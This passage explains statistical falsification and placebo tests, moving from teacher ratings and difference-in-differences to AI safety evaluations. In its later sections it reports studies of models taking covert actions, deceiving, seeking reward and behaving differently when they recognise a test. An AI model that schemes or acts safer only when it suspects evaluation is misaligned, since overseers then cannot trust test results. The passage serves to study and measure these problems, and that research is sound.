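The common model has no separate classroom term, so it counts the classroom variance as part of the teacher variance:

(0.02 + 0.02) ÷ (0.02 + 0.02 + 0.02) = 0.67

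If a class finishes 0.30 standard deviations above its prediction, the teacher's rating is 0.20 under the common model and 0.10 under the other. Half of the higher rating is credit for a good year that does not help predict the next one.

For height, the true teacher variance is presumably zero. With the other numbers unchanged, the common model gives a reliability of 0.02 ÷ 0.04 = 0.5, so each teacher's rating would be half of their class's chance growth. A model that separates out classroom variation gives a reliability of zero, so every teacher's estimated effect on height is zero.

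An analyst needs at least two classes taught by the same teacher in different years to tell the two kinds of variance apart. The teacher's lasting effect appears in both classes, while a building site usually affects only one. The covariance between the two results, or how much they vary together, therefore estimates the teacher variance. For height in New York, this covariance was close to zero or negative. Bitler and colleagues set negative estimates to zero, since a variance cannot be negative. A version of the estimate that lets teachers' quality drift over time gave 0.06 for height in fourth grade, about the same as random shuffling had produced.

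More years of data also make the rating more reliable. With three classes of 25 in three different years, both the classroom and the pupil terms shrink to a third, and the reliability rises from 0.33 to 0.60. But a school that wants to know how a teacher did this year can't wait three years. The model also treats real changes as noise if they last only a year, so a teacher who worked exceptionally hard one year would get little credit. For these reasons, and because many districts lack the data, the model that passed the height test is rarely used outside research.

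### What a failed test could mean

In New York, teachers' apparent effect on height was classroom-level noise. Height is a poor test of Rothstein's original worry that sorting biases the ratings, because schools sort pupils by mathematics scores but hardly ever by height. Mathematics ratings could therefore be biased by sorting even if the height ratings had shown no effect.

Separating out classroom variation doesn't remove every bias either. Bitler and colleagues found that about a third of schools seemed to match particular teachers with pupils of similar mathematics scores year after year. If Ms Adams gets the tutored pupils every year, her advantage will recur just as the effect of good teaching would, and the model will include it in her lasting effect. An impossible effect that disappears the next year is probably noise, but one that keeps recurring suggests bias.

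Ratings can also fail because of the test itself, as in Goldhaber and Chaplin's simulations and in the shared data behind Rothstein's later objection. Simulations can show that sound ratings would fail a test in the same way, but they can't show that the real ratings are sound. Better evidence of that comes from experiments that assigned classes to teachers at random, in which the ratings predicted pupils' scores well on average. A district worried about its own ratings could repeat the Los Angeles experiment by randomly choosing which of two teachers takes which class.

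## When does a falsification test mislead?

The tests of teacher ratings flagged sound ratings as biased and, in one simulation, passed ratings that were badly biased. Both errors also occur in other fields. A false pass is harder to notice, because researchers seldom look further once a study has passed.

### Tests too weak to find a serious bias

Researchers who use difference-in-differences often check whether the two groups were changing in parallel before the intervention. Jonathan Roth (2022) warns in *Pretest with Caution* that these checks may have little power and that relying on their results can make the bias worse.

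Roth searched three leading economics journals for papers from 2014 to mid-2018 that plotted the difference between groups period by period, before and after a treatment. He could analyse only 12 of the 70 he found, mainly because data for many of the others were unavailable. None of the 12 discussed how large a difference in trends its data could rule out.

For each paper, he then calculated the bias that would result if the groups had been drifting apart at a steady rate that the usual test would detect 80% of the time. The bias was often about as large as the effect the paper had reported, and sometimes larger. With a slower drift, which the test would detect only half the time, the 95% confidence interval contained the true effect only 24% of the time in the worst case.

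Suppose the firm with the AI assistant tests everyone six months before the assistant arrives, on the day it arrives and six months later. Suppose also that the assistant has no effect, but its users gain 2 points more than their colleagues in each half-year. If each comparison has a standard error of 1 point, the check on the first half-year detects this drift about 52% of the time. The second half-year contains the same drift, so the main analysis also produces a false significant effect about 52% of the time, when it should do so only 5% of the time. Two years after the assistant arrives, the false effect would have grown to 8 points, but the check would still detect the drift only about 52% of the time.

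More data from before the intervention makes a steady drift easier to detect, but it helps much less if recent events determine who gets the treatment. In Roth's example, a study of COVID-19 cases, trends from before 2019 would be of very little use. An accelerating drift is also hard to detect, because it is small before the intervention and large afterwards.

Roth's sample may exaggerate the problem. If journals prefer papers that pass, weak tests will be more common in published papers than in research as a whole. He recommends calculating the test's power against a bias that would matter, and he provides software for this. If an error of 4 points a year would change the firm's decision, the analyst should calculate how often the check would detect a drift of 2 points per half-year. If it would detect that drift only 52% of the time, a pass would be weak evidence.

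### How passing can make the bias larger

In the firm, the bias after six months averages 2 points. Among samples that pass the check, it averages about 2.4 points, if chance affects all three test days equally. Samples are most likely to pass when chance lowers the users' scores on the day the assistant arrives, because this hides their earlier gain. The same low scores also make their later gain look larger.

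In Roth's simulations, this selection usually added to the bias. With a drift that the test would detect half the time, the selection increased the bias in the average effect by up to 48%, and the bias in the first period after treatment by up to 103%. But for one paper, with a drift that the test would detect 80% of the time, the confidence interval missed the true effect less often in samples that passed the test (61%) than in all samples (86%). If the trends really are parallel, the selection adds no bias.

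A journal that publishes only passing studies may therefore reduce or increase the average bias in the studies it publishes. Suppose half of the studies it receives have the firm's drift and half have none. About 48% of the studies with drift pass, compared with 95% of those without, so a third of the published studies have the drift. The average bias falls from 1 point to 0.8. But if 95% of the studies it receives have the drift, about 91% of the published ones do, and the average bias rises from 1.9 points to 2.2.

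### Putting the burden of proof on the researcher

An ordinary falsification test assumes that there is no bias and looks for evidence against that assumption. A small study can pass because it has too little data to detect bias. In *An Equivalence Approach to Balance and Placebo Tests*, Hartman and Hidalgo (2018) propose using equivalence testing instead, which assumes that the design is faulty and requires the researcher to show that any bias is small.

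The researcher first chooses an equivalence range, which contains the differences too small to matter. In symbols, the researcher has to show that

ε<sub>L</sub> < (μ<sub>T</sub> − μ<sub>C</sub>) ÷ σ < ε<sub>U</sub>

where μ<sub>T</sub> and μ<sub>C</sub> are the treated and untreated groups' averages on the placebo outcome, σ is the standard deviation of individual scores, and the two ε's are the limits of the range. If σ is 20 points, limits of −0.1 and 0.1 allow a difference of 2 points either way. One test then checks whether the data rule out a difference at or above the upper limit, and another whether they rule out one at or below the lower limit. The design passes only if both are ruled out. At the 5% significance level, this is practically the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval to lie inside the range.

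Suppose two studies both find a placebo effect of 1 point, and 2 points is the most that either can tolerate.

| Study | Standard error | 95% interval | Ordinary test | 90% interval | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.0 | −2.9 to 4.9 | Pass | −2.3 to 4.3 | Fail |
| Large | 0.4 | 0.2 to 1.8 | Fail | 0.3 to 1.7 | Pass |

The ordinary test passes the study whose bias could exceed 4 points and fails the one whose bias is almost certainly below 2. Hartman and Hidalgo describe a real case of the second kind, Brady and McNulty's study of how moving the polling places of millions of voters in Los Angeles affected turnout. With so many voters, even tiny differences between the groups were statistically significant, so Brady and McNulty pointed to how small the differences were instead. An equivalence test would have given that argument statistical support.

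The result depends on the range chosen. A bias of 2 points may be tolerable if the estimated uplift is 8 points, but not if it is 2. A researcher could also choose a generous range after seeing the data. Hartman and Hidalgo therefore suggest reporting the smallest range that the data support. Here, that is about 4.3 points either way for the small study and 1.7 for the large one. Readers can then judge whether a bias of that size would matter.

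Eggers and colleagues think equivalence testing is reasonable but could encourage researchers to search for a version of the test that passes. They also note that an imprecise placebo estimate provides little information under either approach. An ordinary test lets a study with such an estimate pass, while equivalence testing counts the imprecision against it.

### A significant effect beside a non-significant placebo

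Suppose the main analysis finds an uplift of 8 points and the placebo analysis finds an effect of 5, each with a standard error of 3. The main effect is statistically significant and the placebo effect is not, so a researcher might report that the effect is real and the test was passed. But the two estimates differ by 3 points, and if their chance errors are independent, that difference has a standard error of √(3² + 3²) = 4.2 and a 95% confidence interval of about −5 to 11. The same bias could therefore have produced both estimates.

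A placebo test can pass even when the estimated placebo effect is larger than the estimated main effect. For example, a placebo estimate of 9 points with a standard error of 5 is not statistically significant, but it would be strange to treat it as zero.

But requiring the two estimates to differ significantly would be too strict. A placebo estimate of 0.5 points would make the uplift more believable than an estimate of 5 does, yet the gap of 7.5 would still not be significant. The researcher should report both estimates with their intervals, so readers can see how much bias the placebo analysis does not rule out.

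### The failures that journals don't print

Researchers usually want a significant main result and insignificant placebo results. Dreber, Johannesson and Yang (2023), in *Selective Reporting of Placebo Tests in Top Economics Journals*, looked for signs that this preference affects what gets published. They registered their analysis plan before searching 11 journals from 2009 to 2021 for papers that mention placebo tests. Of the 540 papers, they kept 377 in which the researchers expected no effect and would have taken a null result as support for their design. They left out randomised experiments. The typical paper reported eight placebo tests.

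If every placebo effect is truly zero and researchers report every test, about 5% of the tests should be significant by chance. Half of these, or about 2.5% of all tests, should point in the same direction as the paper's main result.

| Significant placebo tests | Expected by chance | Average share per paper | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction as the main result | 2.5% | 1.29% | 0.86% to 1.73% |
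| Opposite direction | 2.5% | 1.82% | 1.04% to 2.60% |
| All | 5% | 3.10% | 2.16% to 4.05% |

At least 98.9% of the papers concluded that their placebo tests supported the design. The shortfall is statistically significant in the first and last rows of the table but not in the middle row. This could be because researchers are less embarrassed by a placebo effect in the opposite direction, but the evidence for that explanation is weak because the first two shares do not differ significantly from each other.

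If the 5% benchmark is right, about two in five significant placebo results are missing. The true share is probably higher, because some of the designs must have been biased and should have failed more often than by chance. Researchers may have hidden some of the missing results, but they may also have abandoned some studies after a failed test, which is a good use of the test, and journals may have rejected others.

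Selective reporting makes a published pass less informative. Suppose a researcher runs five independent tests, each with 80% power, and reports only one that the design passed. A faulty design would pass at least one of the five 67% of the time, and a sound design almost always would. By the Bayesian formula given earlier, the reported pass multiplies the odds that the design is sound by only about 1.5, compared with 4.75 for a single test planned in advance.

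Eggers and colleagues recommend registering placebo tests before seeing the data. Otherwise a researcher can analyse several outcomes and then decide which was the main one and which the placebo. Keeping the placebo analysis as close as possible to the main one also leaves the researcher fewer choices to exploit. Readers can also ask why an obvious test is missing.

### Placebos that miss the bias or feel the treatment

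A precise, fully reported test can still miss the main source of bias. Suppose a firm gives an AI assistant to everyone who scores at least 60 on an exam, and an analyst compares people who scored 59 with people who scored 61. The analyst then repeats the comparison at invented cutoffs of 50 and 70 and finds no effect. The main danger is that ambitious employees who knew about the real cutoff worked to get just above it. Nobody had a reason to do this at 50 or 70, so the tests there can't detect it. Eggers and colleagues find that such tests are very common in studies that use cutoffs, and often can't tell which assumption the tests are meant to check. Repeating the analysis at many invented cutoffs does help check the statistical method, because it shows how often the method reports an effect where there is none.

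Chen's study of disaster aid and voting, which Eggers and colleagues also describe, provides a better match. Chen compared turnout in the US election of November 2004 between households that received federal disaster aid and households that applied but received none. He then made the same comparison among households that applied after the election. Their aid could not have affected whether they had voted, but the officials' choices about whom to help might have introduced a similar bias. The test still depends on officials choosing recipients in much the same way before and after the election.

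The treatment may also affect the placebo outcome. Dube, Dube and García-Ponce studied how the availability of assault weapons in neighbouring US states affected gun killings in Mexican towns near the border. Their placebo outcomes were deaths from causes such as accidents and suicide, which might rise if a town was becoming more disorderly in general. But access to guns could itself affect suicides. Eggers and colleagues therefore ask researchers to defend any placebo outcome measured after the treatment began.

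If the treatment affects the placebo outcome, the test can raise a false alarm or hide a real bias. In the firm, the test on car inspections assumed that an assistant for written work doesn't affect inspections. Users might be more motivated than their colleagues, and without the assistant they would have improved 5 points more at inspections. If the assistant leads them to neglect inspections and lowers their scores by 5 points, the placebo estimate is zero, and the test passes even though motivation has biased the result for reports.

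### Trends that are parallel on only one scale

When two groups start at different levels, a test of parallel trends may pass on one scale and fail on another. Suppose that, before any intervention, the success rate rises from 10% to 20% in one group and from 40% to 50% in another. The trends are parallel in percentage points, but the first group's rate doubles while the second's rises by a quarter, and the first group's odds of success grow by a larger factor.

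The choice of scale then affects the estimated uplift. Suppose that in the next period the first group rises from 20% to 30% without an AI assistant, and the second rises from 50% to 65% with one. In each row of the table, we assume that without the assistant, the second group would have changed as much as the first on that row's scale.

| Scale | Earlier change, first group | Earlier change, second group | Second group's predicted rate without AI | Estimated uplift |
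|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | +10 points | +10 points | 60% | +5 points |
| Ratio of rates | × 2 | × 1.25 | 75% | −10 points |
| Ratio of odds | × 2.25 | × 1.5 | 63% | +2 points |

The earlier data support using percentage points, but one earlier period is weak evidence that the rule will hold in future. The rule also cannot hold for long, because five more rises of 10 points would bring the second group from 50% to 100%, where it would have to stop while the first group kept rising. An analyst who tries all three scales and reports only the one that passes has also selected the result.

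The problem disappears if both groups start level and would have finished level without the intervention, because their trends are then parallel on every scale. Random assignment achieves this on average. The problem also disappears if neither group would have changed without the intervention. Mikhaeil and Harshaw (2025) note in *In Defense of the Pre-Test* that Roth and Sant'Anna (2023) have developed tests of whether the parallel-trends assumption depends on how the researcher transforms the outcome. If it does, the researcher needs a reason to prefer one scale.

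Ariella Kahn-Lang and Kevin Lang (2020) argue that the difference in levels itself needs explaining. Whatever put one group at 40% and the other at 10% may also affect how fast each improves. If the stronger group's managers adopt every useful tool early, they will probably adopt the next one early too, and the group may pull ahead with or without the AI assistant. If the stronger group's tasks are easier and will stay that way, its advantage is more likely to stay the same. Passing the test on earlier data doesn't show which explanation is right. There is less to explain when the groups being compared start at similar levels.

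### Limits based on past differences

A researcher can also use the data from before the intervention to bound the possible bias, instead of just declaring a pass or fail. Rambachan and Roth (2023) propose intervals that are valid if the difference in trends after the intervention is not too much larger than the differences before it.

Suppose the gap between users and non-users changed by 1, −2 and 1.5 points in the three half-years before the assistant arrived, and difference-in-differences estimates an uplift of 8 points in the next half-year. If the bias is no larger than the largest earlier change, it is at most 2 points, and the uplift is between 6 and 10. If the bias could be twice the largest earlier change, the uplift is between 4 and 12. The data are compatible with no uplift only if the bias could be at least four times that change. The actual method also widens the interval to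 allow for chance error, including uncertainty about the earlier changes, so a small study gets a wide interval instead of passing easily.

This approach assumes that we can judge from the past how large the bias can be. If a new manager takes over the users' team in the month the assistant arrives, we can't use the three uneventful half-years before that to put a limit on the manager's effect.

Mikhaeil and Harshaw would make this extrapolation only when the earlier differences are small. They argue that groups that have moved roughly together probably respond to the same forces. Groups that have diverged sharply probably don't, so their past differences are little help in predicting future ones. The researcher sets an acceptable level in advance and checks whether the earlier differences fall below it. If they do, the researcher assumes that later differences are no worse and widens the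 confidence interval to allow for them. In large samples, the interval stays valid even though it is computed only when the check passes, provided the true difference isn't too close to the acceptable level.

Mikhaeil and Harshaw tried the method on a pilot policy in Vietnam that abolished elected district councils in some provinces. Before the policy, the trends for educational and cultural programmes were almost parallel, and those for tap water deviated slightly. Both outcomes passed the test, and their intervals were wider than the usual method gives and included zero. Mikhaeil and Harshaw gave no estimate for agricultural centres because the trends had diverged too much. Rambachan and Roth's method would still produce an interval for that outcome, though probably a very wide one. Which approach is better depends on whether a researcher can still infer anything about the size of the bias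 from a large past divergence.

### Allowing for an imperfect placebo

If the placebo outcome has different confounding from the main one, or the treatment affects it slightly, the researcher can put limits on both problems. The fuller version of Rohde and Hazlett's formula is

uplift = main estimate − m × (placebo estimate − true effect on the placebo outcome)

where m is the bias in the main analysis divided by the bias in the placebo analysis. Suppose users improved 12 points more than their colleagues at reports and 5 points more at inspections. The analyst believes that the assistant's true effect on inspections is between 0 and 3 points, because it frees some time for them, and that m is between 0.5 and 1.5. The lowest possible uplift is 12 − 1.5 × 5 = 4.5 points, and the highest is 12 − 0.5 × 2 = 11. If the assistant has no effect on inspections, m would have to reach 2.4 before the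 uplift disappeared.

These limits come from the analyst's knowledge of the firm and cannot be checked against the data. The test can also mislead when the two scores differ in spread. If report scores typically vary twice as much as inspection scores, confounding that is equally strong in standard deviations gives m = 2. The uplift would then be only 2 points, assuming no effect on inspections. Rohde and Hazlett offer a version of the formula that adjusts for such differences, so the analyst can judge how strongly motivation affects each task without also comparing units.

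Ye and colleagues provide similar limits for a placebo population, such as college graduates in a study of minimum wages. Because both populations have the same outcome, the units match automatically. The analyst still has to decide how much the confounding could differ between the two populations.

### Correcting by part of the placebo estimate

In *Placebo tests deserve a model, not just a glance* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman discusses Miha Gazvoda's proposal to correct the main estimate by part of the placebo estimate. Common practice is to subtract all of the placebo estimate or none of it. Medical researchers usually subtract all of it. Economists do the same when they call the method difference-in-differences, but when they call it a placebo test and the result isn't significant, they usually ignore the estimate.

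Suppose the main estimate is 8 points and the placebo estimate is 2, each with a standard error of 3. Ignoring the placebo leaves the estimate at 8 points with a standard error of 3, which doesn't account for possible bias. Subtracting the placebo estimate gives 6 points with a standard error of 4.2, because the result now includes the errors of both estimates. Gelman objects that this doubles the variance, which is a large loss of precision if the placebo effect is just noise.

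A multilevel model can estimate how much of the variation between repeated placebo analyses comes from real biases rather than chance. In a simple version, suppose that the estimates from 20 similar placebo analyses have a variance of 13, of which chance accounts for 9. The other 4 comes from biases that differ between analyses. The best guess is then that 4/13, or about 31%, of any one placebo estimate is bias. If the main analysis has the same bias as its placebo, the corrected uplift is 8 − 0.31 × 2 = 7.4 points. Its standard error rises from 3 to 3.4 because the placebo measured the bias imprecisely.

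This correction assumes that the main and placebo analyses share the same bias, and that the repeated analyses are similar enough to learn from. With only one placebo analysis, the researcher has to supply the 31% from other knowledge, and Gelman says he has no good example of how to do that.

Large datasets make it easier to repeat placebo tests. In *An Evaluation of Difference-in-Differences Methods Using Placebo Event Studies*, Coglianese and Fang (2026) ran more than 134,000 placebo studies across 13 methods. In each study, they picked a state and a date at random, such as Nebraska in October 1998, and estimated the "effect" of an imaginary event there on an outcome such as unemployment, employment or house prices. No method was always the most precise, and the choice of state mattered at least as much as the choice of method. Estimates for large, diverse states such as Texas and Ohio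 varied less than those for Nevada, Alaska or Hawaii, perhaps because Texas is easier than Alaska to approximate with a mix of other states.

A researcher can use the spread of such estimates to judge how large an effect chance can produce in a particular state. But because the events are random, their average effect should be close to zero whatever the method. The estimates therefore can't reveal the bias that arises when a state adopts a policy because its economy is already changing.

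A reader of Gelman's post raised another difficulty. If a researcher subtracts an earlier difference in trends, the corrected estimate assumes that the difference would have continued unchanged. Testing that assumption requires data from a still earlier period, and if the researcher uses those data to correct the estimate again, the new estimate also needs a test.

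## How much of a safety result is due to the safety measure?

Unlike the economists who tested teacher ratings, AI developers can run the same tests on one model with and without a safety measure. But many published safety results come from looser comparisons, such as this year's model against last year's, which mix the effect of the measure with the effects of other changes.

### Two copies of one model

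Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 20% of a set of dangerous requests, and to 6% after a week of safety training. The 14-point drop includes any effect that a week of other training would have had. To measure that effect, the developer can train a second copy of the original chatbot for a week on the same amount of ordinary conversation. If that copy gives harmful answers to 15% of the requests, further training of any kind accounts for 5 of the 14 points, and the content of the safety training accounts for the other 9.

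The relevant figure depends on what the developer would otherwise do. The week of safety training lowers the rate of harmful answers by 14 points compared with releasing the model as it is, but by only 9 points compared with a week of training on other material.

The two copies also need equal testing effort. Suppose testers collect 50 requests that the original model handles badly and find that the trained copy fails on only 10. Because the requests were selected for the original's failures, it might fail on only 35 of them if tested again, through regression to the mean alone. The trained copy may also have weaknesses of its own that nobody looked for. In a fairer test, testers would spend equal time on each copy or use requests chosen without seeing either copy's answers.

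### When the new model is also more capable

Suppose last year's model scored 60 on a test of truthfulness, and this year's model, which received new honesty training, scores 80. If this year's model would have scored 76 without that training, the training added 4 points. The other 16 came from other changes, such as a larger model or better data.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) describe *Safetywashing* as the first systematic study of this problem. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model, weighting the tests to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety test matched their ranking on capability. A positive correlation means that more capable models look safer, and a negative one means that they look less safe.

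| Safety test | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups equally | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful or power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
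| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the first three safety tests ranked models much as another capability test would. *The bitter lesson for AI safety research*, a forum post about the study, reports that around half of the safety tests had a high correlation with capability. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in capability as progress in safety.

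"Safetywashing" counts negative correlations between capabilities and safety scores as low, because nobody could pass off a capability gain as safety progress on a test where more capable models do worse. But a negative correlation also makes uplift harder to estimate, because it can hide a safety measure's effect. If two successive models are both sycophantic in 30% of conversations, a safety measure added to the newer one may seem to have done nothing, even though that model might have reached 40% without it.

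A correlation across models doesn't prove that capability caused the higher safety scores, because the companies that can afford the largest models may also do the most safety training. However, Ren and colleagues found similar correlations (69.7% for TruthfulQA and −65.6% for sycophancy) among base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into chatbots. Differences in safety training are unlikely to explain the correlations among base models.

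A test can still be useful despite a high correlation. The Brier score measures the squared error of a model's stated probabilities, and researchers use it to judge how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Across models, it had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, so it mostly reflected differences in knowledge. Ren and colleagues accept that it may still work for comparing two ways of improving the same model's confidence estimates, since the model's knowledge then stays about the same.

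The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) showed that training can improve safety scores without a more capable model. AI agents retrained small models to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including sycophancy, deception and social bias, and all ten fell. Each method had about 30 minutes of training, so a large gain in general ability is unlikely.

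Chen and colleagues also disqualified any method that clearly lowered scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. This check is lenient because a method failed only if the trained model's whole 95% confidence interval lay below the original model's interval. If each interval extends 4 points either way, accuracy could fall by almost 8 points without disqualifying a method. An equivalence test, described in the previous section, would require evidence that any loss was small.

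### Training models not to scheme

Even comparing one model before and after safety training can mislead if the training also makes the model better at recognising tests. This possibility complicates a well-known result in OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (September 2025), which describes a study with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Scheming means pretending to be aligned with human aims while secretly pursuing others. As a proxy for scheming, the researchers counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task.

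"Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training" tested versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini that had been trained to read a short set of principles against deception and reason about them before acting. The rate of covert actions fell roughly thirtyfold, from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Other researchers had built the more than 180 test situations separately from the training material, so the models had not simply memorised the right behaviour.

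On conversations that resemble real use of ChatGPT, the same training reduced deception only from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI does not fully understand why this reduction was not larger. Part of the contrast with o3's covert actions depends on whether the reductions are compared as ratios or in percentage points. Deception fell by a factor of 2.2, far less than the thirtyfold drop in covert actions, but it fell by 17.2 percentage points, more than the 12.6 points for covert actions. OpenAI warns that the two tests use different methods and are not directly comparable.

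OpenAI considers evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, as one explanation for the fall in covert actions after anti-scheming training. The researchers edited the models' chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. Covert actions became more common when they removed reasoning about being tested and rarer when they inserted it. Awareness had also increased after the training. Some of the fall may therefore come from models noticing the tests more often, and that part would not carry over to real use.

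The size of that part depends on how the original model behaved when it knew about the test:

covert rate = share of tests recognised × covert rate when recognised + share not recognised × covert rate when not recognised

Suppose, with invented numbers, that o3 originally recognised 20% of the tests and acted covertly in 5% of those and 15% of the rest. The total is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 15% = 13%. If the training had only taught it to recognise every test, the rate would have fallen to 5%, so awareness alone could not explain a fall to 0.4%. Suppose instead that o3 never acted covertly when it recognised a test and did so in 16.25% of the others, which also gives a total of 13%. Raising recognition from 20% to about 97.5% would then produce the whole fall without changing how the model behaves in real use.

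OpenAI found that awareness also rose after ordinary capability training. Testing a copy of o3 given the same amount of ordinary training would show how much that training alone reduces covert action.

### Measuring whether a model recognises a test

Later studies show that a model's awareness of being tested is hard to measure and can affect results in more than one way. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, picked 55 harmful requests that often made the open-weight model Qwen3-32B mention being tested. They collected 500 answers to each request and sorted them by what the model's reasoning contained.

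| Reasoning about being tested | Share of answers | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1% | 34.7% |
| The user is testing its abilities | 10.4% | 42.6% |
| The user is testing its safety | 10.9% | 79.8% |
| Both | 7.2% | 54.1% |
| A test of an unspecified kind | 4.0% | 77.2% |

The 45-point gap between the first and third rows does not show that awareness causes refusals, because a blatantly dangerous request may make the model both suspect a test and refuse. Weighting each request equally, regardless of how many aware answers it produced, narrows the gap to 35 points (73.6% against 38.8%). Some confounding probably remains, because a few requests never produced reasoning about a safety test.

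The effect on refusals also depends on the type of awareness. If awareness caused the whole difference in refusals, removing it from the 10% of answers that mention a test of abilities would lower the overall refusal rate by less than 1 point, while removing it from a similar number that mention a test of safety would lower the rate by about 5 points. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a developer reports only the total reduction in awareness.

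Models may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, searched six open-weight models for a pattern of internal activity that separates test questions from ordinary conversation. In every model, the best pattern ranked a test question as more test-like than an ordinary one over 70% of the time, yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness in the text. The correlation between the pattern and signs of awareness in the text never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models a randomly chosen pattern correlated at least as strongly. Counting a model's statements about tests may therefore miss most of what it has recognised.

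The UK's AI Security Institute measures models' awareness of being tested in two ways, according to *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026). It counts how often a model mentions testing unprompted, and it shows the model the record of a finished task and asks whether the task was an evaluation. It does the same with records of real use, to check that the model doesn't call everything a test. Heidari and colleagues recount that one outside evaluator declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

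A model's awareness that it is being tested can make it look less safe. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes models that continued to misbehave in tests even though they seemed to recognise them. The paper suggests that they were acting out what they thought the researchers expected. Safety training that made such a model more aware of tests would look less effective than it is.

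An unchanged result can also mislead. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares an earlier and a later version of a model from the o3 line. The later version reasoned more about how graders would judge it, but clear signs of reward-seeking stayed roughly level. The paper's preferred explanation is that reward-seeking had grown and the extra reasoning about graders had spoiled the measurement.

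### Changing random neurons as a control

Medical researchers sometimes compare an operation with a sham operation, in which the surgeon makes the incision but leaves out the step that is supposed to help the patient. The comparison separates the effect of that step from the effect of being operated on. Researchers who alter a model's internal activity need a similar control, because almost any large disturbance might change the model's behaviour.

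Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) used a sham intervention in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*. They looked for neurons, the small units inside a model, whose activity changed most when the model wrote that it was being tested. They then held 5,000 of these neurons at their usual level for other text. Before the intervention, between 12.6% and 51.8% of answers included reasoning about being tested, depending on the model and test. Afterwards, at most 1.4% did. For the sham, they did the same to an equal number of random neurons in the same layers. This had little effect, which shows that the choice of neurons mattered.

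The sham was more informative for unspoken awareness, which the researchers measured with an internal score before the model began to reason. The score fell by 1.98 when they held 30,000 chosen neurons fixed, and by 1.07 when they held 30,000 random ones fixed. More than half of the apparent effect would therefore have come from disturbing any 30,000 neurons. Read and colleagues (2026), whom Zhuang and Aranguri cite, likewise found that unrelated changes to a model could match the effect of changes designed to suppress awareness.

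Suppressing the chosen neurons also made QwQ-32B, one of the models, refuse fewer harmful requests. Feng and colleagues attribute only 4% to 10% of this fall to the missing text about testing, and refusals fell even in answers that had never mentioned a test. The same neurons also directly made the model more likely to refuse. When the researchers preserved that effect while still suppressing talk of tests, about half of the lost refusals came back. Unspoken awareness of being tested might explain some of the rest.

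These results concern refusals in open-weight models, so we can't use them to estimate what share of o3's improvement came from awareness. But they show that an intervention aimed at awareness can change safety behaviour through a different mechanism. Editing the written reasoning, as OpenAI did, avoids this overlap, though an edit may change more than the reasoning's mention of a test.

Feng and colleagues also compared three stages in the training of another model, OLMo 3. Its outputs mentioned tests about equally often after the first two stages and much more often after the third, which trained it on tasks whose answers a program can check. Successive versions of a model may therefore differ in awareness of tests as well as in capability, even if the safety training stays the same.

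### Rewards that ignored the answer

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a sham form of mathematics training, so it is evidence about capability training and not about safety. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. The paper replaced the program's checks with random rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still improved by 21.4 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, compared with 29.1 points when training rewarded correct answers.

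From a before-and-after comparison, a researcher would attribute all 29.1 points to the correct rewards, but they added 7.7 points more than random rewards, the sham. The same random rewards often failed to help Llama and OLMo models, so a researcher can't measure the sham effect in one model and subtract it from another's results.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to a quirk of the training algorithm, GRPO, which limits how far one update can change the probability of each word. Suppose the limit is 20% of the word's current probability. A word at 2% can rise only to about 2.4%, but the limit for a word at 90% would be 108%, so it never stops that word from rising. Random rewards push words up and down equally often, and without the limit the pushes would cancel out on average. With the limit, words that were already likely tend to gain. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing computer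 code, and under spurious rewards it went from doing so 65% of the time to more than 90%. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues reproduced the bias in a choice between two equally good options. GRPO drifted towards whichever option was more likely at the start, while a simpler standard algorithm did not.

A rival explanation is that the model had already seen the test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, reports that when given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems, while a Llama model could complete 3.8%. The gains from random rewards also largely disappeared on a newer mathematics competition, AIME 2025. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the inner workings of Qwen models and argues that training with spurious rewards makes them retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

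*Checking the Checkers* lists a third view, that the bias in GRPO is too small to matter and that strong models from several families can improve under random rewards. The studies differ in their models, prompts and settings, and the review considers the question open. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses training with random rewards to find out what a model can already do. In one experiment, the problems were strings of random tokens, and the outcome differed sharply depending on whether the prompt included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Evidently, the prompt can bring out abilities that the model did not learn from the reward.

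For safety training, the closest equivalent would be a copy of the model trained for as long but rewarded at random for refusing or complying. If that copy also became much safer, the developer would know that its carefully chosen rewards caused only part of the original model's improvement.

### An untrained score that was too low

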